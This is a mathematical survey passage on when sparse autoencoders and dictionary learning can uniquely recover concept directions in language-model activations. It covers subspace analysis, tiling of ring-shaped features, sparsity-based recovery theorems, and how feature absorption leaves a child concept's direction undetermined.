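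Under the theorem, the distribution determines the block sizes, but estimates of them also depend on a threshold. No two groups look exactly independent in a finite sample, so a search that required exact independence would put everything into one block. Theis therefore treats small dependences as zero. In a test with 40 dimensions and added noise, his method recovered all ten block sizes, which ranged from 1 to 6, but he calls the choice of threshold non-trivial.

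### When one block fills the space

A chain of dependences can join concepts that have little to do with each other. If hospital depends on nurse, nurse on uniform, and uniform on school, all four will usually end up in one block. (A lucky change of basis can still undo a dependence, as it did for the four points in the first section.)

Whitening alone leaves d(d−1)/2 angles free, and so does a single irreducible block of d dimensions. For a layer with 512 dimensions, that is 130,816 angles. If the sources formed 256 pairs that were independent of each other, only 256 angles would stay free. But if 12 sources were independent and the other 500 formed one block, 124,750 angles would stay free. The theorem therefore removes most of the ambiguity left by whitening when all the blocks are small, but very little when one block contains most of the sources.

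Blocks of concepts are probably large. In the dictionary that Peng and colleagues examined, parent-child pairs give each latent about 1.75 links on average, not counting ordinary correlations. If links were random, that average would join about 71% of the latents into one connected group, and an average of three would join about 94%. Real links aren't random and latents aren't true sources, so these figures only indicate how quickly groups merge as links are added.

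Superposition causes a more basic problem, even when every source is independent. Suppose three independent, non-Gaussian sources have atoms in a plane, no two of them parallel. Any coordinate of the plane cancels at most one atom, so any two coordinates u and v share at least one source. By the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, two sums that share a non-Gaussian source can't be independent, so the activation vector x is irreducible.

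The same reasoning works in any number of dimensions. x splits into two independent parts only if every non-Gaussian source has its atom entirely inside one of two complementary subspaces. Networks that use superposition generally violate this condition. ISA then returns the whole space, even when overcomplete ICA, discussed in the previous section, could identify every atom. Researchers looking for subspaces in a language model have therefore kept blocks but replaced independence between them with sparsity.

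### Concepts that need several dimensions

So far the blocks have consisted of separate concepts that depend on one another, but a network might also represent a single concept in several dimensions. Engels and colleagues argued that language models have such multidimensional features, with days of the week and months as examples. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) shows both arranged in rings in layer 8 of the language model Mistral-7B. Moving an activation vector around a ring changed the model's predictions about the calendar, so the model seems to use the ring to make those predictions.

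The tokens that name a month, taken alone and represented as 12 points on a circle, pass the test of irreducibility. If two coordinates of the plane were independent, the points would form a complete grid. But a grid larger than 2 × 2 has three points in a line, and a line meets a circle in at most two points. The same argument holds for the seven weekdays. It would fail for the four seasons if they were evenly spaced on a circle and equally frequent, because they would form the corners of a square. A square is a 2 × 2 grid, so the ring would split into two independent sources with two values each. A circular arrangement is therefore not enough to establish that a feature is irreducible.

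A dictionary with one direction per latent can represent a ring in two ways. It can use a few atoms that span the plane and activate two at a time, or it can place many atoms around the ring and activate one at a time. Interpretability researchers call the second arrangement tiling. Under tiling, each latent responds to one stretch of the ring, and nothing in the dictionary indicates that the latents are part of the same ring.

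How many tiles a ring needs depends on the error allowed. With N evenly spaced atoms and one active at a time, the worst-placed point on a ring of radius 1 is off by sin(π/N). An error of at most 10% takes 32 atoms, and 1% takes 315. If two latents may be active, three atoms reconstruct the plane exactly. Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version. If a feature fills part of a subspace with m dimensions and the dictionary may use only k < m latents on it, the number of atoms needed for an error ε grows at least in proportion to

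(1/ε)^((m−k)/k)

In tests on synthetic features with 16 dimensions, about 32 atoms accounted for 90% of what a TopK SAE with 64 active latents wrote into a feature's subspace. With 32 active latents, that number rose to 647. For features with four dimensions, it stayed near 8 in both settings.

Tiling lowers L1, so it can occur even when the dictionary is allowed to use enough latents. With four evenly spaced atoms (two axes in both directions), points on the ring have an average L1 of 1.27. With eight atoms it falls to 1.05, and with 12 to 1.02. The lower limit is 1, which a point reaches if it lies exactly on an atom, as each of the twelve months would with one atom per month.

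Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, if a feature spreads evenly over a sphere and the penalty isn't too large, adding any new direction in the feature's subspace to an orthogonal basis lowers the expected loss. For an input that uses every axis, the L1 penalty shrinks each coefficient by λ. For an input on a diagonal of the plane, this leaves an error of λ along each axis, or λ√2 along the diagonal. Since λ√2 is greater than λ, a small coefficient on a diagonal atom reduces the squared error by more than it adds to the penalty. The proof assumes optimal codes and an L1 penalty, so it doesn't show that TopK training favors tiling when enough latents are available.

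### Dictionaries made of blocks

Two designs from 2026 give each latent a subspace instead of a single direction. One is Dalili and Mahdavi's subspace-aware sparse autoencoder (SASA). *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) applies block-sparse featurizers, a method from Fel and colleagues, to models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements.

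In both, each block g has an encoder E_g that computes a low-dimensional vector, p_g = E_g x (plus an offset in the robot version). The block's score is the length of this vector, ‖p_g‖. The dictionary keeps the blocks with the highest scores, sets the others to zero, and adds up the contributions D_g p_g of the blocks it kept. (In training, the robot version also multiplies the score by the size of D_g and chooses the blocks across a whole batch of inputs.) The length of p_g indicates how strongly the feature is present, and its direction indicates the feature's value, such as which month. With blocks of size one and coefficients of either sign, this becomes a version of a TopK SAE.

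The axes inside a block are arbitrary. Rotating p_g and turning D_g to match leaves the score and the reconstruction unchanged, which is the same freedom ISA has after whitening. Coordinates inside a block are not penalized separately, so tiling within it brings no benefit. A two-dimensional block could hold the plane spanned by city and capital, and a capital would then use one place instead of two.

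SASA's guarantees are narrower than those for ISA. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that SASA's optimum recovers a feature's subspace in a single block if only one block is active at a time and the data contain only that feature, spread evenly over a sphere. For several features, they cite a condition that suffices to find the active blocks if the dictionary is already known. Their main experiment has 20 active blocks, for which the condition requires the cosine between any two directions from different subspaces to be below 0.026. Two random directions in the experiment's 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.036, so real dictionaries probably fall outside this guarantee.

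That experiment used GPT-2 Small, an older language model. SASA had 4,096 six-dimensional blocks, 20 of them active, and the SAEs had the same total of 24,576 directions, 120 of them active.

| Measure | SASA | Best one-direction SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Model's predictions preserved | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| First-letter absorption (lower is better) | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Family absorption (lower is better) | 23.9% | 46.4% |
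| Identifying the family member | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Accuracy of verbal explanations | 83.2% | 88.4% |

First-letter absorption is how often the main latents for a word's first letter do not activate while another latent represents the letter. Family absorption is a related measure for ten families, such as weekdays, colors and countries. The fourth row reports whether the units that detect a family can also be used to identify which member is present, with at most six directions for each method.

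Blocks give slightly worse reconstruction, probably because 20 joint choices are less flexible than 120 separate ones, and they are harder to describe in words. Their advantage on families arises partly because the test scores a whole SASA block but only individual latents of an SAE. When Dalili and Mahdavi reduced the blocks to two dimensions, family absorption rose to 43.4%, close to the best SAE's rate. The first-letter test is a more even comparison because it scores single coordinates for every method, although the axes inside a block are arbitrary.

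Interventions suggest that some blocks match what the model uses. In prompts that called for a month, removing the months block's subspace from Mistral-7B's activation lowered the total probability of month names from 86.1% to 40.9%. In other prompts, adding a vector from the block raised this probability from 5.6% to 78.7%, while adding vectors from another block or random vectors of the same length never raised it above 8.3%.

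The robot experiments gave more mixed results. The researchers searched for the smallest set of features that would redirect a robot arm from one object to another, then measured how much of the effect carried over to new scenes. For features of the instruction, 84% of the effect carried over with about two three-dimensional blocks, and 82% with 3.5 SAE latents. For visual features, 85% carried over with 20 blocks, but 97% with 36 SAE latents. Comparing the number of features also favors the blocks, since 20 blocks contain about 60 coordinates.

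Neither design reliably recovers the sizes of the subspaces, even though the data determine those sizes under ISA theory. SASA adds a penalty that shrinks unneeded dimensions. On synthetic data, the penalty lowered the effective dimension of blocks that matched one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2, which is still far from 1. Blocks that matched eight-dimensional features kept an effective dimension of 7.9.

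A block with spare dimensions can also hold several features. In GPT-2, a single SASA block responded to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region of the block. These may be one feature, or several that share a block because an active block counts only once toward sparsity, however many features it holds. The uniqueness theorem could help distinguish these cases. A block's code has only six coordinates, so one could run ISA on the inputs where the block is active and check whether the code splits into independent parts. But weekdays and months rarely occur on the same token, and features that exclude one another are dependent, so ISA would keep them together even if the network represents them as separate concepts.

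## Can sparsity replace independence?

Independent subspace analysis leaves mutually exclusive concepts in one block, but exclusion does no obvious harm to a sparse dictionary. If dogs and birds never appear in the same input, the inputs with dogs reveal the dog direction without interference from the bird direction. Uniqueness theorems based on sparsity depend mainly on which combinations of concepts occur, and much less on how often.

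### Locating an atom where planes meet

Some sparse-dictionary theorems still assume independence. In 2012, Spielman, Wang and Wright proposed a polynomial-time algorithm that recovers both the dictionary and the codes. As Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) note in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, its guarantee assumes a Bernoulli–Gaussian or Bernoulli–Rademacher model of the codes. In these models, each coefficient is independently zero or non-zero, and the non-zero values are random (Gaussian, or ±1). Every combination of concepts can occur, but because the concepts are independent, the result doesn't cover correlated ones such as hospital and nurse.

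Hillar and Sommer (2015), among others, instead place a condition on how varied the codes are. Peng and colleagues summarise this work as showing that, if the codes are varied enough, only one dictionary of M atoms can describe every input using at most K of them.

The case K = 2 shows why. Suppose every pair of concepts occurs together in infinitely many proportions. The inputs that combine *French* with *hospital* then lie on infinitely many lines through the origin in the plane spanned by a_French and a_hospital. A rival dictionary that also uses two atoms per input has only finitely many planes. Any plane that differs from this one shares at most a line with it, and finitely many lines can't cover all these inputs, so one of the rival's planes must be the same plane. The same holds for *French* and *music*. The two planes meet along a_French, so the rival's matching planes do too. If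 every set of four of the rival's atoms is linearly independent, two of its planes can meet in a line only if they share an atom, so the shared atom must be a_French.

Peng and colleagues secure the last step with the *lower restricted isometry property*. All atoms have length 1, and there is a constant γ > 0 such that

‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every v with at most 2K non-zero entries

The limit is 2K because two codes with K active atoms each can differ in up to 2K entries. If both codes gave the same x, their difference v would satisfy Av = 0, and the condition forces v to be zero. If the dictionary is known, x therefore determines the code, even when there are more atoms than dimensions. Randomly chosen atoms very likely meet the condition if d is at least some multiple of log M that depends on K and γ. A dictionary with two atoms pointing in exactly opposite directions never meets it, because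 equal amounts of them cancel.

The condition doesn't favor the true atoms over combinations of them. For example, the pair a_city and (a_city + a_capital)/√2 satisfies it with γ = 0.54. Any reason to prefer the true atoms therefore has to come from the codes.

### The only efficient dictionary

Peng and colleagues call their version of rich codes *K-richness*. Codes are K-rich if, for every set S of K concepts, the codes of all possible inputs that use only concepts in S cannot be covered by finitely many subspaces of dimension less than K. For K = 2, this means that every pair of concepts must occur together in infinitely many proportions. If hospital and nurse always had strength 1 when present, their joint codes would lie on one line and the condition would fail. A combination can be arbitrarily rare, because K-richness depends only on which inputs are possible, not on how likely they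 are.

With 131,072 atoms and K = 128, K-richness requires about 10⁴³⁹ sets S, far more than the number of tokens in any corpus. It is therefore an idealised assumption about the inputs a model could receive.

Theorem 1 states that if the codes are K-rich, the true dictionary is the only *efficient* one that reconstructs every input exactly. A dictionary is efficient if it satisfies the restricted isometry property and at least one of these conditions:

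- It has M atoms and uses at most K per input.
- It uses fewer than K atoms per input, whatever its size.
- It has fewer than M atoms and uses fewer than 2K per input.

The first case is the classical result. For the second, the same covering argument as before shows that a single set of active atoms in the rival must span the K-dimensional space of each S, so that set needs at least K atoms.

In the third case, which is new, a rival dictionary that drops even one atom must use at least 2K atoms on some input. A simple example reaches this limit for K = 1. Three atoms lie in a plane, with a₃ between a₁ and a₂, and only one is active at a time. A dictionary without a₃ can still reconstruct every input, but it needs two atoms for inputs along a₃.

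The proof links each true atom to the rival atoms that reconstruct it. Suppose the rival uses fewer than 2K atoms on every input. Any group of up to 2K true atoms is linked to at least as many rival atoms, because the true atoms in the group are linearly independent. If the group has at most K true atoms, it is linked to at most 2K − 1 rival atoms, because one set of active rival atoms covers the whole group. Peng and colleagues prove that these two bounds are enough to pair every true atom with a different rival atom, so the rival has at least M atoms. Their result extends Hall's marriage theorem, a classical result on when such a pairing exists.

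For typical atoms, a smaller dictionary costs much more than a factor of two. Peng and colleagues also prove that for almost every choice of atoms, a rival with M′ atoms (more than d, but fewer than M) must on some input use at least

K′ ≥ 1 + (d − 1)(M − M′)/M

atoms. In 3,072 dimensions, the size of the Gemini embeddings they studied, a dictionary with 10% fewer atoms would need at least 309 of them on some input, however small K is.

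Theorem 1 doesn't cover a dictionary that has more than M atoms and also uses more than K per input, so an SAE of this kind could fit the data exactly with different atoms. In practice, SAEs don't reconstruct activations exactly and probably have fewer latents than there are concepts, so analyzing them requires a different theorem.

### What an undersized dictionary recovers

Theorem 2, the *recovery principle* of Peng and colleagues, covers dictionaries with m < M atoms that only approximate the data. It assumes that exactly K concepts are active on every input. It also requires the two conditions from the first section: when one concept is present, each other concept is absent with probability at least ρ, and the strengths of the active concepts have a density between two positive bounds.

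The learned dictionary must satisfy the restricted isometry property and use at most K atoms per input. Its squared error must be within a constant factor C₀ of the lowest error possible for a dictionary of its size.

Let pᵢ be the probability that concept i is active, and sort the concepts from most to least common. The *tail mass*

T(m) = p₍ₘ₊₁₎ + … + p₍M₎

is the average number of active concepts per input that are not among the m most common. Theorem 2 states that for every accuracy η < 1 there is a constant C, independent of m and M, such that the dictionary recovers every concept with

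pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

Recovery means that some learned atom has a cosine above η with aᵢ. It also means that some latent, with a suitable threshold, detects the concept with an F1 score above η. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of occurrences detected.)

The proof first bounds the learned dictionary's error. A dictionary that kept only the m most common atoms would have a squared error of at most K × T(m), so the learned dictionary's error is at most C₀K × T(m). If concept i is much more common than this bound, the dictionary must accurately reconstruct most of the inputs that contain it. The longest part of the proof shows that when a dictionary accurately reconstructs the inputs with a given support, a single set of K learned atoms spans nearly the same subspace as the true atoms in that support.

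Intersecting the learned sets then identifies the atom for concept i, as in the K = 2 example. For every other concept k, the pairwise condition guarantees a well-reconstructed support that contains i but not k. These supports therefore share only i, and the matching learned sets share only one atom.

If m = M, the tail mass and the lowest possible error are both zero, and Theorem 2 gives exact recovery of every concept that occurs. This version of uniqueness requires only that each concept sometimes occurs without each other one, not that every combination of K concepts occurs. It therefore allows mutually exclusive concepts, even though they violate K-richness.

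For smaller dictionaries, the guarantee is weak. If prevalence falls with rank i as i^(−α), with α > 1, the number of recovered atoms grows at least in proportion to m^(1−1/α), where m is the dictionary size. For α = 2, a dictionary must be four times as large to double the number of atoms it is guaranteed to recover.

The constant is a bigger problem. The proof builds a sequence of K nested balls, each smaller than the last by a factor of at least 16K, and C depends on a high power of the final radius. For K = 32, the lowest value in Peng and colleagues' main experiments, the C in their proof exceeds 10³⁰⁰⁰ whatever the other parameters are. Since no probability exceeds 1, a concept could meet the condition only if the tail mass were practically zero. Theorem 2 therefore describes what happens as the tail mass vanishes and gives no usable estimate for a particular SAE. Peng and colleagues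 say that the bound is probably loose, because SAEs in their simulations recovered a much larger share of the atoms. (They used AI to prove the final versions of the theorems, and they provide formal proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.)

The theorem also doesn't show that training finds a near-optimal dictionary. It assumes a low error and allows the codes to be any sparse function of the input. An SAE's encoder can compute only some of these functions, and gradient descent may settle on a poor solution. Ordinary training doesn't enforce restricted isometry either. Peng and colleagues' experiments on real SAEs test consequences of the theorem, such as whether latents in small SAEs reappear in larger ones, but not these assumptions.

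### Correlated sources with a full rectangle of values

Research on disentanglement has reached a similar idea without sparsity. It aims to learn representations in which each coordinate matches one underlying factor, such as an object's shape or color. Two factors have *independent support* if every value of one can occur with every value of the other, so their joint support is a full rectangle. They can still be strongly correlated. In an example from *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022), photographs mostly show cows on grass and camels on sand, though a cow on sand is still possible.

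*Desiderata for Representation Learning* (Wang and Jordan, 2022) derives the condition from causality. Two features that don't causally affect each other can still be correlated through a common cause. But if the common cause never makes any value of either feature impossible, each feature can still take its full range of values whatever the other's value is.

For concepts that are simply present (1) or absent (0), the joint supports of the four kinds of dependence look like this:

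```
            correlation    nesting    co-occurrence    exclusion

second = 1     ●   ●        ·   ●         ·   ●          ●   ·
second = 0     ●   ●        ●   ●         ●   ·          ●   ●

first =        0   1        0   1         0   1          0   1
```

Correlation changes how often each corner occurs but keeps the full rectangle. The other three kinds each remove at least one corner.

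In the linear case, geometry explains why a full rectangle determines the atoms. If there are as many atoms as dimensions, each source has a limited range, and every combination of values occurs, the codes fill a box with edges parallel to the axes. A linear change of basis keeps the edges parallel to the axes only if each new coordinate is a rescaled copy of an old one. The density inside the box doesn't matter. The argument needs only the corners, so it also works for concepts that are only present or absent.

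Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) prove a more general result in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*. The mixing can be linear or polynomial, as long as x determines z. The sources must be bounded, each pair must have independent support, and each source's values must fill an interval near each end of its range. The sources are then identifiable up to order, scale and a constant shift. In the linear case, independent support replaces the independence that Comon's theorem requires, and many correlated sources have it.

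Ahuja and colleagues mixed six or ten sources by polynomials into 200 observed variables, then searched for coordinates with independent support and matched them to the true sources. They scored the matches by the average correlation within each pair, which was between 0.91 and 0.99 when the sources were independent and uniform. The score fell to between 0.59 and 0.73 when some sources influenced others, so that not every combination of values was possible. Scores were high for uniform sources that were correlated with each other, so the missing combinations probably caused the low scores, rather than the correlation.

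Nesting is distinct from correlation in theory, but the difference can be hard to detect in practice. Suppose one capital in 200 occurred without *city*, perhaps because the network failed to register *city*. The correlation between the two concepts would fall only from 0.429 to 0.426, but the support would gain its fourth corner and the atoms would become identifiable. That corner would contain only 100 tokens in a million, so a little noise could hide it. In Peng and colleagues' theorem, ρ would be at most 0.005 instead of 0, and when ρ is this small, the constant in their proof grows in proportion to 1/ρ.

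The diagram also leaves out variation in strength. Suppose the strengths of *city* and *capital* vary independently between 0 and 1 when both are present. Some capitals then have a *city* strength close to zero, so the codes come arbitrarily close to the missing corner. The filled region is a square except for part of its boundary, and its edges are still parallel to the two atoms. The corner is clearly missing only if the parent's strength stays well above zero, or if the child's strength can't exceed the parent's.

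Roth and colleagues turned independent support into a training penalty. For each pair of coordinates, they form every combination of the values that occur in a batch of inputs. They find the combination that is farthest from its nearest pair of values that actually occurred together. The penalty is the sum of these distances over all pairs of coordinates. In tests on more than 20,000 models, it improved a standard disentanglement score by up to 61% over existing methods.

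This penalty doesn't favor either of the two descriptions of city and capital. The missing combination is (0, 1) for the sources *city* and *capital*, and (1, 1) for *city that is not a capital* and *capital*. Both are at distance 1 from the nearest point.

Independent support also can't replace sparsity in a dictionary with more atoms than dimensions. Ahuja and colleagues assume that x determines z without further constraints, which is false for such a dictionary.

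### Guarantees for sparse autoencoders

Two papers from 2025 analyse SAEs themselves, including how the encoder computes the codes. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies SAEs that have no offsets and use the same weights to encode and decode. It assumes that the sources are independent and identically distributed, each absent with probability S.

Their first theorem concerns superposed atoms that form opposite pairs or polygons, as in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. The true atoms then minimise the reconstruction error, but the codes can still be wrong. In one of their examples, the atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the true code is (0.5, 1.0, 0.8), which gives the activation vector x = (0.5, 0.2). An SAE with the true atoms returns (0.5, 0.2, 0), which gives the same x. No method could determine from x alone which code is true,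 because opposite atoms violate the restricted isometry property.

Cui and colleagues get full recovery in the limit where sparsity S approaches 1. If no two atoms form an acute angle and there are as many latents as concepts, the true atoms are the only optimum, and the codes are correct too. But in this limit, almost every input that contains any concept contains only one. This removes the problem of dependence, so the theorem can't be extended to concepts that often occur together, such as hospital and nurse, just by dropping the independence assumption.

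Chen and colleagues allow several concepts per input and don't assume a probability model for the codes. Each input has at most a fixed number of active concepts, and a concept can't be too weak on average when it is present. The atoms must be nearly orthogonal. The most restrictive condition limits co-occurrence: for n concepts and every pair i and j,

P(j is present | i is present) ≪ 1/√n

Under these conditions, they prove that the atoms are identifiable up to a small error, even if n is unknown. Another dictionary that meets the same conditions may split an atom into several, but some non-negative combination of the pieces must approximately equal the original atom.

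The co-occurrence condition also excludes many independent concepts. If j is independent of i, the probability of j given i equals the frequency of j. A concept such as *city*, present in 10% of tokens, would violate the condition in any dictionary with 100 or more concepts. With 131,072 concepts, every concept would have to appear in far fewer than 0.28% of tokens.

Chen and colleagues also address training, which Peng and colleagues' theorems don't cover. Chen and colleagues' algorithm adjusts each latent's offset to control how often the latent is active. They prove that a simplified version, which trains only the weights and keeps a fixed negative offset, recovers all the atoms, assuming the atoms have independent Gaussian entries. In simulations with 256 atoms in 48 dimensions, recovery dropped sharply as the highest conditional probability approached 1/√256, or 6.25%. This threshold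 seems to be a limit for this algorithm, though not necessarily for other ways of training an SAE.

### Which dependence breaks which condition

The table compares the conditions for the four kinds of dependence, assuming that strengths vary enough to satisfy K-richness wherever the combinations allow it.

| Kind of dependence | K-richness | Each sometimes occurs without the other | Independent support | Low co-occurrence |
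|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | holds | holds | holds | fails if strong |
| Nesting | fails | fails for the child | fails* | fails |
| Exact co-occurrence | fails | fails | fails* | fails |
| Mutual exclusion | fails | holds | fails | holds |

(*With freely varying strengths, the support can still fill the rectangle except for part of its boundary.)

The last row also matters for nested concepts, because the alternative description of *city* and *capital* uses mutually exclusive sources. Suppose that *city* and *capital* always have the same strength when both are present, but that this strength varies between capitals. All capitals then lie along the single direction a_city + a_capital. The sources "city that is not a capital" and "capital" each occur without the other, so the pair meets the pairwise condition of Theorem 2.

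If the rest of the data also meet the theorem's conditions under this description, with exactly K active concepts per input, a large enough near-optimal dictionary recovers a_city and a_city + a_capital. The original description fails the conditions and needs one more atom for every capital. Sparsity makes the dictionary unique here, but it differs from the one we assumed generated the data.

Chen and colleagues' theorem covers neither description. The original pair co-occurs too often, and the alternative's atoms are far from orthogonal, with a cosine of 0.71.

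If the two strengths vary separately, a single atom no longer covers all capitals. For nested concepts like these, Peng and colleagues prove a separate theorem, which guarantees that we can recover when each concept is active but not its direction.

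## When one concept implies another, what exactly is left undetermined?

A dictionary can show correctly when a nested concept is active and still give it the wrong direction. The reason is one line of algebra. Let p be the parent, c the child, and λ any number. Then

z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p + λz_c) a_p + z_c (a_c − λa_p)

Replacing the child's atom a_c with a_c − λa_p and the parent's coefficient z_p with z_p + λz_c leaves the reconstruction unchanged, because the added and subtracted λz_c a_p terms cancel. Every dictionary therefore has alternatives that fit equally well.

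For most pairs of concepts, sparsity rules these rivals out. For example, if p is *hospital* and c is *nurse*, then z_p is zero on an input with a nurse but no hospital. The rival's coefficient for *hospital* on that input is λz_c, so the rival uses two atoms instead of one. But if c never occurs without p, the parent's coefficient is already non-zero wherever the child's is, so the rival uses no extra atoms.

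### One capital, many codes

This example applies the identity to *city* and *capital*, with both amplitudes equal to 1. An ordinary city has the code (1, 0) in every row.

| λ | Atom for *capital* | Code of a capital (city, capital) | Cosine of the atom with a_capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | a_capital − 2a_city | (3, 1) | 0.45 |
| 1 | a_capital − a_city | (2, 1) | 0.71 |
| 0 | a_capital | (1, 1) | 1 |
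| −0.5 | a_capital + 0.5a_city | (0.5, 1) | 0.89 |
| −1 | a_capital + a_city | (0, 1) | 0.71 |

If λ is positive, both coefficients stay positive and both concepts are active on the same inputs as before, so non-negativity and the L0 count allow any positive λ. Restricted isometry sets an upper limit, because the atom for *capital* turns toward −a_city as λ grows, and nearly opposite atoms almost cancel. This limit is loose. With γ = 0.1, λ can reach about 7, where the atom for *capital* has a cosine of only 0.14 with the true one.

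If λ is negative, the parent's coefficient on a capital shrinks to z_p − |λ|z_c. If the amplitudes are equal, it stays positive until λ = −1, where it reaches zero on every capital. The *city* latent is then active only on the 8% of tokens with ordinary cities. This is full feature absorption, and it gives the alternative dictionary from the first section. That dictionary has an average of 0.10 active atoms per token instead of 0.12, which is why a sparsity penalty favors it.

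A sparse autoencoder can implement this whole range. Chanin and colleagues give the weights for λ between −1 and 0, using δ = −λ. The *city* latent has encoder direction a_city − δa_capital, so its activation is 1 on an ordinary city and 1 − δ on a capital. The *capital* latent has encoder direction a_capital for every δ. Reconstruction is exact for every δ from 0 to 1, and the same weights work for positive λ. So λ changes the child's decoder direction and the parent's encoder direction, but not the parent's decoder direction or the child's encoder direction.

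Variation in strength rules out the negative half of the range of λ. If the strengths of *city* and *capital* vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the inputs with capitals fill a square, as in the previous section, with edges along a_city and a_capital. Non-negative codes can only reach points in the wedge between the two atoms. A positive λ turns the atom for *capital* away from a_city, which widens the wedge, so the square still fits. A negative λ narrows the wedge, leaving 25% of capitals outside it at λ = −0.5 and half at λ = −1. Peng and colleagues allow the child to be stronger than the parent for some inputs, so only λ ≥ 0 remains in their version of the identity.

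The true atoms span the narrowest wedge that contains the data, so a method that looked for the edges of the square could still find a_capital. Reconstruction and L0 alone cannot identify it, because the wider wedges score equally well on both.

Trained autoencoders tolerate some error, so they can still end up with a negative λ. In one simulation, Chanin and colleagues gave the parent's magnitude a variance of 0.1 and kept the child's magnitude at 1. The parent's latent had an activation of 0.22 when the parent's true magnitude was 1, 0.12 when it was 0.9, and 0 when it was 0.75. The child's latent stayed at about 1.27.

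These numbers fit the identity with λ = −0.78. Subtracting 0.78 from the parent's magnitude gives 0.22, 0.12 and a negative number, which ReLU sets to zero. The child's atom would be a_c + 0.78a_p, with length 1.27, and rescaling it to length 1 raises its coefficient from 1 to 1.27. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption. The parent's latent mostly still fires, but its activation no longer measures how strongly the parent is present.

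### What survives in a nested pair

The parent's atom does not have the same freedom as the child's. If we try to mix some of the child into it, the identity becomes

z_p a_p + z_c a_c = z_p (a_p − μa_c) + (z_c + μz_p) a_c

The atom for *capital* now has the coefficient μ on every ordinary city, where it used to be zero, which raises the average number of active atoms from 0.12 to 0.20. The ordinary cities therefore fix the direction of a_city, as long as the method counts non-zero coefficients.

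| Property | Status | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's direction | fixed if the parent also occurs alone | a_city |
| Plane spanned by the pair | fixed | contains all city tokens |
| Child's direction modulo the parent | fixed | a_capital plus any multiple of a_city |
| Child's amplitude | fixed up to scale | 1 on every capital |
| When the child is active | fixed | 2% of tokens |
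| When the parent is active | fixed, except under full absorption | 10% of tokens, or 8% |
| Child's own direction | free | any row of the first table |
| Parent's amplitude when the child is present | free | 1 + λ |

"Modulo the parent" means that we ignore any amount of a_p in the child's atom, which leaves the part of a_c perpendicular to a_p. In the running example, that part is a_capital itself, but only because we assumed orthogonal atoms. A sparse dictionary could not distinguish this case from one where the true atom is a_capital − a_city and *city* is twice as strong in capitals as in other cities.

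The choice of λ affects interventions. Researchers often test what a latent does by removing its contribution from the activation vector. Removing the *capital* latent's contribution from a capital's activation vector leaves (1 + λ)a_city. This is the vector for an ordinary city when λ = 0, twice that vector when λ = 1, and zero when λ = −1. Researchers would describe all three experiments as "ablating the capital feature".

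Cosines between atoms are no more reliable. Two sibling concepts with orthogonal true atoms get a cosine of 0.5 if both have λ = 1 or both have λ = −1, and −0.5 if one has λ = 1 and the other has λ = −1.

A further requirement can settle λ, but the value depends on the requirement. Requiring orthogonal atoms gives λ = 0 here. Requiring uncorrelated codes gives λ = −0.92, which corresponds to the atom a_capital + 0.92a_city from the discussion of whitening. Requiring as few active atoms as possible gives λ = −1.

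Another option is to fix the decomposition in advance when constructing the dictionary. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) starts from known vectors for named concepts and makes each atom the difference between a concept and its parent. An image of a cat is then a sum of *animal*, *mammal minus animal* and *cat minus mammal*. One purpose is to avoid explaining the image with the single concept *cat*, which would be the sparsest explanation.

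In our example, this convention returns a_capital if the vector for *city* comes from ordinary cities. If that vector is instead the average over all cities, it equals a_city + 0.2a_capital. The difference for *capital* still points along a_capital, but the vector for *city* is 11 degrees away from a_city. We also have to know the concepts and their hierarchy in advance to use this method, so it doesn't help us discover them.

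### The hierarchical recovery theorem

Peng and colleagues' Theorem 3 identifies which nested concepts are active on each input, but not their directions. It covers N families, each with one parent concept and two children, though Peng and colleagues say it can be extended to more children. Exactly L families are active on each input, and each contributes its parent and exactly one child, so K = 2L concepts are active.

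They call a distribution of inputs *hierarchical regular* if it also meets these conditions:

- When one family is active, any other given family is absent with probability at least ρ > 0.
- Given which families are active, each child of an active family is the one present with probability at least κ > 0.
- Given the support, the strengths have a density between two positive bounds, as in Theorem 2.

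The choice of child in one family may depend on the choice in another, and the strengths may depend on each other too.

Let pᵢ be the probability that family i is active, and let T(n) be the average number of active families per input that are not among the n most common. The learned dictionary has m atoms and meets the same requirements as in Theorem 2. Theorem 3 then states that, for every accuracy η < 1, there is a constant C, independent of m and M, such that every family with

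pᵢ ≥ C × T(⌊m/3⌋)

has one latent for the parent and one for each child that detect their concepts with F1 scores above η. The division by three is there because each family takes up three atoms.

In this model a parent never occurs without a child, so our two concepts don't quite fit until we add a second child, *other city*. Each city token then contains either *capital* (2% of all tokens) or *other city* (8%), and κ is at most 0.2. In the proof, C is proportional to 1/κ, so it is at least 2.5 times as large as it would be with two equally common children.

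The proof reuses the main step of Theorem 2, which matches the subspace of each well-reconstructed support to a set of learned atoms. If we intersect all the supports that contain *city*, only *city* remains, because some of them contain one child and some the other. The matching learned sets therefore share one atom. If we intersect all the supports that contain *capital*, both *capital* and *city* remain, so the matching learned sets share two atoms. One of these is the atom already found for *city*, so the other must belong to *capital*. All we know about its direction is that the two atoms together span nearly the right plane.

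The argument also implies that the learned atom for *city* lies close to the line of a_city, even though the parent never occurs alone, because two planes, one for each child, are enough to locate it. This result is not part of the theorem's statement.

The condition on strengths is essential. Its lower bound rules out strengths that are always equal, since a single atom would then reconstruct every capital and the *city* latent could stay inactive. A latent's coefficient is approximately a weighted sum of the true strengths, and some weights may be negative. The upper bound keeps the strengths from clustering where this sum is close to zero, which could make the latent miss its concept most of the time.

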